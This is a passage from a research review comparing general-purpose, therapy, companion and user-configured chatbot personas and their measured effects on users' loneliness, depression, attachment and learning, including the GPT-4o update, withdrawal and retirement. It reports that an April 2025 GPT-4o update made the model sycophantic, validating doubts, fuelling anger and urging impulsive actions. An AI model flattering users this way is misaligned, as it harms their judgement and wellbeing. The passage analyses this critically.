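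The trials mostly agree on wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of friendliness on emotional or social health, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of condition on loneliness, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions left people in similar emotional states. The exception is the drop in social satisfaction. An effect of 0.20 is about the smallest that the trial could reliably detect, and it came from one exploratory measure among many, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. This result could also matter most for a default persona, because small changes in how people feel about their friends would add up over hundreds of millions of users.

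The trials also paid participants to talk on a schedule to a chatbot they had not picked. Someone who opens ChatGPT because she can't sleep chooses when to talk, what to talk about and how long to continue. Paid ten-minute sessions could understate the effect on her. They could also overstate the effect on the many people who would never discuss their feelings with a chatbot unless a researcher asked them to.

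## Direct comparisons of general, specialised and user-configured chatbots

The trials of friendliness, voice and agreement each changed how a single chatbot behaved. Nobody in them used a therapy or companion app, so they can't show whether such an app affects people more or less than ChatGPT does. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to one product or the other.

### A therapy app against ChatGPT

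*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta et al., 2026) compared a specialised chatbot with a general one in 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. One group was asked to complete nine sessions in three weeks with ChatMind, an app that offers solution-focused therapy, a brief method in which the therapist helps the client find a small practical step towards a goal. A second group was asked to have nine conversations with ChatGPT. The third group used neither and only answered the questionnaires at the start and end.

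The ChatGPT group used the ordinary consumer app, which ran on GPT-4o and switched to a smaller version when free users reached their message limit. Some participants may have had custom instructions or saved memories. Even so, the group's chatbot was much closer to the default persona than one that researchers build through a model's API.

The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, with signs arranged so that a positive number means more improvement.

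| Outcome | ChatMind against no chatbot | ChatGPT against no chatbot | ChatMind against ChatGPT (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
| Severity of depression and its effect on daily life | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
| Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Wellbeing | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

Only the two effects on depressive symptoms were statistically significant, and both are uncertain. ChatMind's effect was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .046, one-sided), and the ChatGPT comparison was exploratory and uncorrected. On a 27-point scale, symptoms fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the group with no chatbot. Both differences are smaller than the change of about 3.3 points that clinicians usually look for.

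The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome, but this doesn't show that they work equally well. The interval for the difference in depressive symptoms includes an advantage of 0.46 for ChatMind, which is about as large as its benefit over no chatbot, and an advantage of 0.39 for ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues designed the trial as a pilot and based its minimum sample size on an effect of 1.24. They report that psychotherapy for depression typically has an effect between 0.11 and 0.61, so the trial was far too small to detect a realistic difference between two chatbots.

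The team did not measure attachment, reliance or trust, so the questionnaires would not have shown whether participants who became less depressed also came to depend on the chatbot.

In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. These figures are not quite comparable, because the ChatMind app logged the sessions people started, whereas ChatGPT users confirmed their own conversations each week. Kuta and colleagues also report two sets of dropout figures that don't match. In the first, 64% of the ChatMind group, 60% of the ChatGPT group and 65% of the third group answered the final survey. In the second, 66%, 47% and 44% of the same groups dropped out. The team's test for uneven dropout (χ² = 5.14) can be reproduced from the second set. If the second set is right, the ChatMind results rest on about a third of that group.

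The main analysis included all participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they had followed the instructions. Among those who had, depression fell slightly more with ChatGPT than with ChatMind, but the difference was again not significant.

Kuta had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped develop the app. Researchers without ties to the company analysed the data. A bias in the company's favour would have made ChatMind look better than ChatGPT, so it can't easily explain why the trial found no clear advantage for ChatMind.

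### What differed besides the persona

The trial compares two products, and their manner was only one of many differences between them.

| Feature | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Solution-focused therapy, one step at a time | None; the conversation could go anywhere |
| Length | Sessions of about 10 or 30 minutes | At least 10 minutes |
| What participants heard about it | AI therapy | A general chatbot, to talk to as if it were a therapy chatbot |
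| Safeguards | Detects crisis language and refers the user to a national helpline | OpenAI's own |
| Access | A promo code, for an app new to everyone in the trial | A free download, open to people who already used it |
| Technology | Generative AI with its own prompts and architecture | GPT-4o and its smaller version |

Some of these differences may have cancelled each other out, so the personas could have had quite different effects without any difference in the totals. For example, a structured method could have helped people while the promo code and repetitive sessions put them off.

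Asking people to use ChatGPT as a therapist made the two tasks more alike, which was sensible for a comparison of treatments, but it also made the ChatGPT group less like ordinary users. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that many people tell a general-purpose chatbot about their distress while using it for writing or everyday questions, without having chosen a mental health tool. Someone who asks about a tax form and then mentions that she can't sleep has not prepared for therapy, and may judge the reply differently from someone who has.

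### Waiting lists and word games

Most trials of specialised chatbots do not compare them with a general-purpose chatbot. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that experts had trained for mental health treatment, against a waiting list. *The Digital Mirror* describes the trial as a month of treatment for 210 patients. Such a trial can show whether using Therabot is better than waiting, but not whether it is better than using ChatGPT, which could also give people attention, a reason to expect improvement and a place to write down their worries.

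Comparing results across separate trials is an unreliable substitute for a direct comparison. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds that chatbots offering cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than control conditions did. This is close to the 0.44 for ChatGPT in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, but the studies had different patients and control groups, and their results varied a good deal, so the match could easily be a coincidence. For anxiety, the pooled effect was close to zero (0.03).

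*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is even harder to use because it had no control group. It followed 299 American adults who used a model trained for mental health, and their depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks. That figure can't be compared directly with ChatMind's 0.47, because it is the whole change from before to after, while ChatMind's is what remains after subtracting the change in people without a chatbot. All the participants had at least moderate symptoms when they joined, and people who join a study when they feel bad often improve without help.

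*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play text-based word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games also take up time and create a daily routine, so neither factor could explain a difference between the groups. Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships.

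This is mildly reassuring about three weeks of Replika. But with about 90 people on each side, a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It would probably miss an effect as small as the 0.20 drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks with a flattering chatbot. The result also cannot show whether Replika's persona is safer or riskier than ChatGPT's, because nobody in the trial used ChatGPT.

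Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company or support more strongly tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their social lives more. The researchers measured this effect by how far each answer was from neutral, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" scored the same. The finding therefore identifies people whom a companion may affect more, but doesn't show whether it does them good or harm.

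*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a two-week trial in which 160 people used one of two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot. One version included generative AI and the other followed written rules, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. Both versions offered the same programme through the same friendly character, so the trial tested the effect of the technology rather than the persona. Researchers could test the effect of a persona by varying it and keeping the technology the same.

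### Tutors that hold back the answer

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues compared a general assistant with a specialised version among high-school mathematics students. One group had a largely unrestricted AI assistant, another had a tutor with safeguards based on teachers' advice, and a third had no AI. Access to AI improved students' work during practice. In a later exam without help, students who had used the unrestricted assistant did worse than the group without AI. The tutor mostly prevented this loss but did not produce a gain.

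The specialised version therefore did less harm than the general one, but probably not because it was warmer or colder. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), the tutor gave hints rather than solutions. A student who receives a full solution can finish the exercise without learning the method, whatever the chatbot's tone. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of a chatbot doing the user's work by default than about the effects of its tone. The unrestricted assistant was part of the experiment rather than a consumer app, but it solved whatever a student typed in, much like general-purpose chatbots usually do.

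A general chatbot does not always impair learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* also cites a study in which off-the-shelf generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain remained a week later, and was larger for students who asked the AI to explain concepts than for those who had it write for them. Students presumably chose how to use the AI, so this difference may reflect existing differences between the students. Together, the two studies suggest that the harm to learning depends heavily on whether the chatbot replaces the student's own work.

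Other tutoring trials do not include a general-purpose chatbot with its default persona. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compares human tutors with LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, among 165 students in five British secondary schools. Human tutors supervised LearnLM and approved 76.4% of its draft messages with almost no changes. Students tutored by LearnLM did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors, but a general-purpose chatbot might have done as well as LearnLM under the same supervision.

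*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial in which 187 dental students learned practical skills from videos with or without ChatGPT, and another in which 77 used either ChatGPT or an ordinary literature search for an assignment. Both trials test whether ChatGPT is useful in medical training, but neither compares it with a specialised medical chatbot.

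### A caring companion and a plain assistant

An experiment on loneliness comes closer to isolating the effect of the persona, because all its chatbots ran on GPT-4. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,381 people talk to one of three chatbots for 15 minutes. The first was Jessie, a companion told to be caring and friendly but not too enthusiastic. The second was a general assistant told to be formal and concise and to avoid personal interaction. The third could help only with grammar, simple arithmetic and unit conversion.

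The table gives average ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Version | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard | Chatbot's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| General assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited assistant | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the general assistant by 2.1, a modest difference (d = 0.38). The difference in feeling heard was very large (d = 1.93).

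De Freitas and his co-authors conclude that the companion worked mainly because people felt heard, and partly because they thought it performed well. In their statistical model, feeling heard accounts for 6.1 points of the difference in relief and perceived performance for 2.7. These add up to 8.8 points, but the total difference was only 6.6, so the rest of the model must offset the other 2.2. The exact division is therefore doubtful. Feeling less lonely may also have led people to rate the chatbot more generously.

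Besides having different instructions from the companion, the assistant had no personal name, displayed "Processing your request, please wait" instead of "Jessie is writing", and marked each message as coming from an AI system. The experiment therefore changed both the persona and what users were told about the chatbot. Earlier experiments found that people feel less close to a partner when they believe it is an AI, so the label on each message may have contributed to the gap.

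A commercial chatbot's default persona would probably fall between the companion and the general assistant. No company selling a general-purpose chatbot would forbid it to sound personal, and people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues rated GPT-4.1's usual manner above the midpoint of the warmth scale. If so, a companion persona provides less than 6.6 points more relief than the default.

People also rated the companion's performance higher than the general assistant's, even though both used the same model. Part of this difference may have been real, because the scale covered skills such as keeping track of the conversation, which are less evident in terse replies. But if a caring manner also makes a chatbot seem more capable than it is, people could trust it too much. The experiment could not test this because it included no wrong advice.

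In a separate experiment by the same team, people talked to the companion every day for a week. Their loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each conversation. Loneliness also fell over the week among people who only answered the daily questions, and the companion users' advantage over them did not grow. A daily conversation seems to bring brief relief rather than a lasting change. Of the people who talked to the companion, 23% dropped out, compared with 14% of the others, although the result held when the team included the dropouts.

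### Presets, custom instructions and operator prompts

Operator prompts, custom instructions and presets (ready-made styles or modes that some developers offer) usually add instructions without retraining the model, so comparing a configured chatbot with its default is easier than comparing two separate apps.

Such instructions can still change much more than tone. An operator's prompt may restrict the topics, rename the chatbot or tell it to refer users elsewhere. A study mode may withhold answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that even a prompt that only asks for warmth can affect an existing model's accuracy.

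Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, tested an operator-style prompt. They assigned 60 Afghan women to three groups. One group talked for an hour to GPT-4 without special instructions, another talked for an hour to GPT-4 instructed to be a supportive listener, and the third waited. The women lived in Afghanistan, where the Taliban restrict women's work and education, and had reported poor to moderate wellbeing. They rated their anxiety and depression before the conversation and a week after it, on a scale where 42 is the worst score.

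| Group (20 women each) | Before | A week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
| GPT-4 without instructions | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

The fall with the supportive listener and the rise with plain GPT-4 were both statistically significant, but the change in the waiting-list group was not. Sahab and colleagues suggest that plain GPT-4 may have made women feel worse because it showed too little empathy.

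The scores give little support to that suggestion. Women who talked to plain GPT-4 ended the week with an average score within a third of a point of the waiting-list group's. The GPT-4 group had started with the lowest average, so part of its rise may be a return to typical levels. Overall, an hour with plain GPT-4 seems to have made no clear difference.

The supportive listener's advantage is more convincing but probably smaller than it looks. Its group improved by 5.75 points more than the plain GPT-4 group, but it had started 2.30 points worse and finished 3.45 points better. With only 20 women in each group, even the 3.45-point estimate is very uncertain.

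In one example, the instructions also changed more than the chatbot's warmth. When a woman said she felt depressed, plain GPT-4 expressed sympathy, replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and advised her to talk to someone else. The supportive listener recommended professional help too, but offered to keep talking. Women rated the listener's emotional responses higher (12.0 against 7.4), but thought the two chatbots understood them equally well. The benefit may have come from the offer to keep talking rather than from a kinder tone.

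The listener's prompt also included an instruction not to comment on women's decisions, even unwise ones. This may have been a reasonable precaution for women in danger, but it could make a general-purpose chatbot sycophantic. Sahab and colleagues measured distress and perceived empathy, so they can't show whether the prompt made the listener sycophantic.

Plain GPT-4 was a default in that it had no special instructions, but the team used it through OpenAI's programming interface in January 2024. About a year later, the trial by Kuta and colleagues used a less cautious ChatGPT, which did seem to reduce depressive symptoms. The two studies also differed in the number of conversations and in the participants' circumstances. Developers keep changing how their chatbots respond to distress, so a prompt that improves the default one year may do little to improve the next year's version.

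Trials of presets, like those of other specialised tools, can lack a comparison with the default chatbot. Gemini's Guided Learning feature, for example, lets a general-purpose chatbot act as a tutor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial of the feature in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Some classrooms used it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the others continued with standard teaching. The trial therefore compares the feature with ordinary lessons, but not with Gemini's default.

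### Expectations that users bring with them

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people who already used Replika or Character.AI to talk to a new chatbot, Study Bot, once a week. The participants rated Study Bot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion. In the first week 110 people took part, and 84 remained in the fourth.

Study Bot, which the researchers call generic, ran on GPT-4.1 as a lightly configured companion rather than with the model's default persona. Its system prompt began "You are an AI companion" and instructed it to listen to whatever users had on their minds. It also received the earlier conversations as context. It had no name or elaborate character, and its chat window looked like any other.

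People's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot on every measure. The average ratings of the two were fairly close after the first conversation, moved apart in the second week and came closer again from the third. The table shows how far Study Bot's ratings were below those of people's own companions on seven-point scales, with asterisks marking statistically significant gaps.

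| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55* | 0.33* | 0.27 |
| Attachment questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.79* | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92* | 1.17* | 0.95* | 0.81* |
| Expected distress without the chatbot | 0.65* | 0.65* | 0.73* | 0.64* |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that most responses converged within the month. Scores on their attachment questionnaire did converge, but the measures closest to separation distress did not. After four conversations, people still found Study Bot more replaceable than their own companion and expected to miss it less. In the last week, 9 of the 22 measures still differed significantly. Less engaged participants were also more likely to drop out, as the researchers acknowledge, so the average could have risen partly because people who disliked Study Bot had left.

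One conversation is too little for a relationship to develop, so in the first week people probably judged Study Bot partly by what they had learned to expect from their own companion. A user who is used to confiding in Replika may confide in Study Bot immediately and read its polite replies as affection. As the novelty wears off, she may notice how Study Bot differs from Replika, which would fit the wider gap in the second week.

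The correlation could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything, or because some see a mind in any chatbot that answers them. To show that experience with one chatbot changes reactions to another, researchers would have to randomise the first chatbot. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues partly did this. Participants given a friendly version came to see AI assistants in general as more conscious than those given a distant version did. This supports the idea that impressions spread from one chatbot to others, although the participants did not then spend weeks with a new one.

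If expectations do carry over, the same default persona will affect people differently depending on what they used before. A former Replika user might become attached to ChatGPT's default persona, while someone who has only used ChatGPT for spreadsheets might not. Companies that build companion apps could then influence how people respond to general-purpose chatbots, and vice versa.

### The persona and the choice of it

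Users who configure a chatbot differ from those who keep the default even before they start. Suppose that people can select a warm or a plain persona, and that researchers later ask how sad they would be to lose it. Let W be the people who select warm and P the people who select plain. The difference between their averages is

E[Y(warm) | W] − E[Y(plain) | P] = {E[Y(warm) | W] − E[Y(plain) | W]} + {E[Y(plain) | W] − E[Y(plain) | P]}.

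The first pair of braces contains the effect of the persona on people who want warmth. The second contains selection, the difference between the two groups that would remain if everyone had the plain persona. Suppose people who choose the warm persona average 50 points of sadness but would have averaged 45 with the plain one, and people who choose the plain persona average 35. The persona then causes 5 points of the 15-point difference, and selection accounts for the other 10. Surveys that find Replika users feel closer to their chatbot than ChatGPT users do also combine these two parts.

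Choosing a persona may itself affect users. Vera, the woman in Massachusetts who came to love a customised Claude, shaped its persona, Theodore, over many months. Someone else given an identical Theodore on the first day might have found him charming or merely odd. People may value a persona more because they made it, or because it suits them well. A trial that lets only some people choose can detect an effect of choosing by comparing users who selected the persona they wanted with users who wanted the same persona and happened to be given it.

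Giving users the persona they like best is not necessarily safe. In the menu experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the participants picked the sycophantic chatbot. A system that followed these people's preference would flatter them more, and their satisfaction would not show whether it had improved their judgement.

Random assignment removes selection, but it can also hide how strongly a persona affects the people who would seek it out. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, people who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and wanting company is also one of the reasons people give for using companion apps. A trial that assigns such an app to the general public may therefore find a small average effect, even if the effect on the app's usual users is large.

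## What happens when the chatbot is withdrawn or its persona changes

Researchers can study a chatbot's usual users by recruiting them and taking the chatbot away from some of them at random. Companies do something similar, without the random assignment, when they retire a model or suddenly change its persona. But withdrawing a chatbot removes everything it does, not just its persona.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

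Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The researchers gave the second group a short break rather than none to make it harder for participants to guess which answers the team hoped for, and to keep dropout similar in the two groups.

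A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device. Among those who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. The team analysed those who didn't fully comply as part of their assigned groups, so complete abstinence may have a somewhat larger effect than the figures below suggest.

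Participants normally used their own accounts and settings, so the experiment compares the consumer product with no AI at all. Most participants probably had something close to the default persona. They used the chatbot mainly for practical purposes. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4%, a fifth said they had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

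The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes (p = .028) |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Number of interactions, reported daily | +0.15 | Yes |
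| Time spent socialising, reported daily | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, reported daily | −0.05 | No |

An effect of 0.10 is small, enough to move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The abstract says the break significantly increased the time people spent socialising. The average difference between the groups was not significant, but the gap between them grew significantly over the two weeks.

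Unlike the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, the experiment had a group without a chatbot. If removing the assistant changes average loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, changing only its tone would probably change it less, unless the assistant has good and bad effects that largely cancel out.

### Help that people would have asked of each other

Zhao and colleagues explain the result by displacement: AI takes over tasks for which people would otherwise have turned to somebody else. Someone who rings her mother for a recipe, instead of asking ChatGPT, will probably talk with her about other things too. Asking someone for help with choosing a product or brainstorming for work can also lead to conversation beyond the task.

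This could happen under any persona. A curt chatbot with a good recipe replaces a phone call to another person as thoroughly as a charming one does, even if the user is not attached to it, flattered by it or wrong to trust it. The persona might still matter slightly. A pleasant manner could attract more questions, and a chatbot that sometimes suggested asking a colleague could lead users to ask people a few of those questions instead. The experiment tested neither possibility, because it studied only one product and its removal.

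Participants' accounts partly support the displacement theory. At the end, the team asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. Nearly 19% described seeking more contact with others, but only 7.7% explicitly mentioned asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others mentioned more free time and fewer distractions (9.2%), or being more present in conversations (8.5%). Some of the benefit may therefore have come from spending less time on a screen, as in earlier experiments where people gave up social media.

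People who spent more time with AI each day did not have a larger fall in loneliness (p = .965), although the theory also predicts that heavy users should gain most from a break, since AI has replaced more of their requests. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more (p = .021), and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. That is possible, but people who opened an account early may also differ from later users in other ways. Daily use may have shown no effect because participants estimated it poorly.

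In an exploratory analysis, people who were socialising more, or enjoying it more, after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. The team randomly assigned the break but not the socialising, so it is uncertain whether the change in socialising or the change in loneliness came first. People who already feel less lonely may find it easier to go out.

### How firm the result is

In the 14-day group, 85.9% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. Payment is a likely reason for the difference, since participants who complied with the long break received an $80 bonus, while those with the short break received $5.71 for answering the same surveys.

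The difference matters if the people who stayed for the larger bonus were unlike the rest. If everyone who would have finished with the short break would also have finished with the long one, the extra finishers make up 11.7/85.9, or about 14%, of those who finished in the 14-day group. To create a gap of 0.10 on their own, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations more than other people's, which is unlikely. But a fall of only 0.1 more would be about enough to push the p-value above .05. The team adjusted for missing answers, but the methods they used work well only if the information already collected accounts for who left. So dropout probably did not produce the whole effect, but it could have made a doubtful result statistically significant.

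Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the effect they found. They measured loneliness five times, which made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have, but still imprecise for such a small effect. Judging from the p-value, a study like this would detect a true effect of 0.10 only about 60% of the time. The significant estimates would average about 0.13, because some would reach significance only when chance inflated them. The true effect may therefore be smaller than the published one.

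The team had also planned a different main analysis, which compared only the first and last surveys. They say that this kind of analysis gave estimates of similar size and direction, but it uses less data, so a result this close to the threshold might not remain significant.

Participants reported all the social outcomes themselves. They knew whether they had gone without AI for two weeks and may have expected the break to do them good. Only one of the later self-reports can be checked against usage records. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group, but records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference between the groups. The self-reports may still be accurate, because the records cover fewer people and only one assistant.

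In that follow-up survey, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16. About 76% of the original 14-day group and 66% of the other group answered, 442 people in total. If participants had returned to their old use of ChatGPT, something else, such as a renewed habit of asking friends, would have to explain a lasting benefit. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no part in the design or analysis, and the finding is unfavourable to its product.

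### The four lives of GPT-4o

Zhao's participants agreed to lose ChatGPT for a fixed time and knew they would get it back. Users of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's default persona until August 2025, had no such agreement. In less than a year, OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, reversed that change, replaced the model, brought it back for some users and then retired it.

The first change came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had meant to improve the default personality but had relied too much on short-term feedback. It trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the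 trial by Kirk and colleagues, enthusiasm for friendly versions faded, which supports this explanation.

OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it", but gives no measurements of the update's effect on users' trust or judgement. A staggered rollout would have left a comparison group, but OpenAI released and withdrew the update generally.

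The second, larger change came on 6 and 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users (Lai, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). Users protested within hours. Days later OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's manner.

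OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface after 13 February, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users were building their own versions that way. Newer models let people choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

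Until August 2025, GPT-4o was a default model in ChatGPT, so a user could grow fond of it without choosing it. After that, anyone who talked to it in ChatGPT had paid for a subscription and selected an older model, so its remaining users were a self-selected group, much like people who pick a companion app. Evidence about attachment to GPT-4o from before that month therefore concerns a default, while later evidence concerns a model its users chose.

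### Replika and ChatGPT users after an update

In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026), De Freitas and three co-authors used the arrival of GPT-5 as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can study as if they had. They compared it with the removal of erotic role-play from the Replika app in February 2023. The company removed the feature after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and adults in other countries lost it too.

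The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. A language model classified each post by mood and emotion and marked those that described a "lost" or altered chatbot. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). The table combines these results with details of the two changes from Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*.

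| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Rise | 25 points | 13 points |
| What the company did | Removed erotic role-play | Replaced the model with a reportedly colder, less sycophantic one |
| Warning | None | Advertised GPT-5 in advance |
| What the product is for | Companionship | Any task |

Subtracting one rise from the other gives

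(38 − 13) − (33 − 20) = 12 percentage points.

Economists call this a difference in differences. It removes any fixed difference between the forums, such as ChatGPT users' greater readiness to complain before the update. It does not isolate the effect of having a companion persona rather than a general-purpose one, because the two communities faced different changes, experienced them in different ways, and were not otherwise alike.

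The two changes differed in kind. Replika users lost a sexual and romantic function, and some took its removal as a personal rejection. ChatGPT users got a new model that differed in both manner and ability. Users might have been angrier at a general-purpose chatbot that suddenly refused a favourite activity than they were at GPT-5, and Replika users might have been less angry about a mild change of tone.

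The amount of warning also differed, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5, but users who knew it was coming may not have known that they would lose GPT-4o. One user Lai quotes complained of losing it "without prior notice".

The most important difference may be who posts on each forum. Someone who joins a Replika forum probably has a companion, while a ChatGPT forum also attracts people who want help with code. Suppose that half the posts on the ChatGPT forum come from people who care about the persona. If the share of negative posts rises by 25 points among those posts and by 1 point among the rest, the forum's overall share rises by 13 points. Attached users of the two products could then have reacted equally strongly. The real proportions are unknown, but one result fits this explanation. Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about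 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, a much smaller gap than the one between the two forums' rises.

A rise in the share of negative posts doesn't show how many people became unhappier, because the share also grows when angry users who seldom post begin to do so, or when contented users have nothing to add. But negative posts on the Replika forum jumped abruptly at the time of the update and were above their earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days, which is good evidence that the update upset people on the forum.

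El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* gives effect sizes for sadness of d = 2.67 for Replika and 1.41 for ChatGPT, and for signs of poor mental health of 1.72 and 0.63. These are much larger than the effects of 0.1 to 0.2 in the trials. Even a rise in negative posts from 13% to 38% would give an effect size of only about 0.6 if individual posts were compared, so the figures probably compare daily averages, which vary much less. They should not be compared with effect sizes for individual people.

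### Grief or annoyance

Users also complain about minor interface changes, so angry forum posts are weak evidence of an emotional bond. De Freitas and his co-authors tried to separate disappointment from mourning in one of seven surveys, which together had 1,452 participants. They asked active Replika users to imagine losing their companion and, for comparison, a favourite app, brand, video game character, voice assistant, car or pet. The users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing the companion than at losing the other things, but they expected to mourn it more than everything except the pet.

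The result is decent evidence that these users regard their companion as more than a good app, because if they were exaggerating every answer about Replika, they should have reported more disappointment too. But they were imagining a loss, and people may misjudge how long they would mourn. Replika's current users are also the ones who liked it enough to stay.

On the forums, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to mention poor mental health and to want the old version back, whichever of the two products they used. De Freitas takes this as support for attachment theory. One would also expect this pattern if people who were already struggling relied on the chatbot more and wrote more about their troubles. Harvard Gazette notes that the classification covers words such as "depressed" in a post and cannot establish whether anyone was ill.

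De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that change a model's warmth. Following this advice would spare some users distress but make a harmful persona harder to correct. The April 2025 reversal removed flattery that OpenAI considered unsafe, and GPT-5 reportedly toned down sycophancy along with warmth. Users' grief shows that the old persona mattered to them, but the experiments on agreement give some reason to doubt that it was good for them. Advance notice and a period with both models available would ease the loss without committing a company to keep the old persona forever.

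### Losing a tool and losing a friend

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025 that used #Keep4o, the slogan of the protest over GPT-4o. Two researchers coded every post by theme. About 13% of the posts (192) expressed reliance on the model for work, and 27% (402) expressed an emotional bond with it. Another 59% received no code.

The first group described losing a working method. They had learned the model's quirks and built routines around it, and they found GPT-5 less creative. One had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its disappearance "a huge blow". Such users can be furious about an update without being emotionally attached to the chatbot. A fall in satisfaction after a change of model therefore can't be used to measure attachment, especially for a general-purpose product.

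The second group described the chatbot as a friend, a comforter or a home. Some mourned a named character. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and another regretted not being able to say goodbye to Hugh. These people had chosen to use the chatbot and kept talking to it without being paid, whereas the sadness at stopping in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came after participants had been paid to talk to a chatbot for a month.

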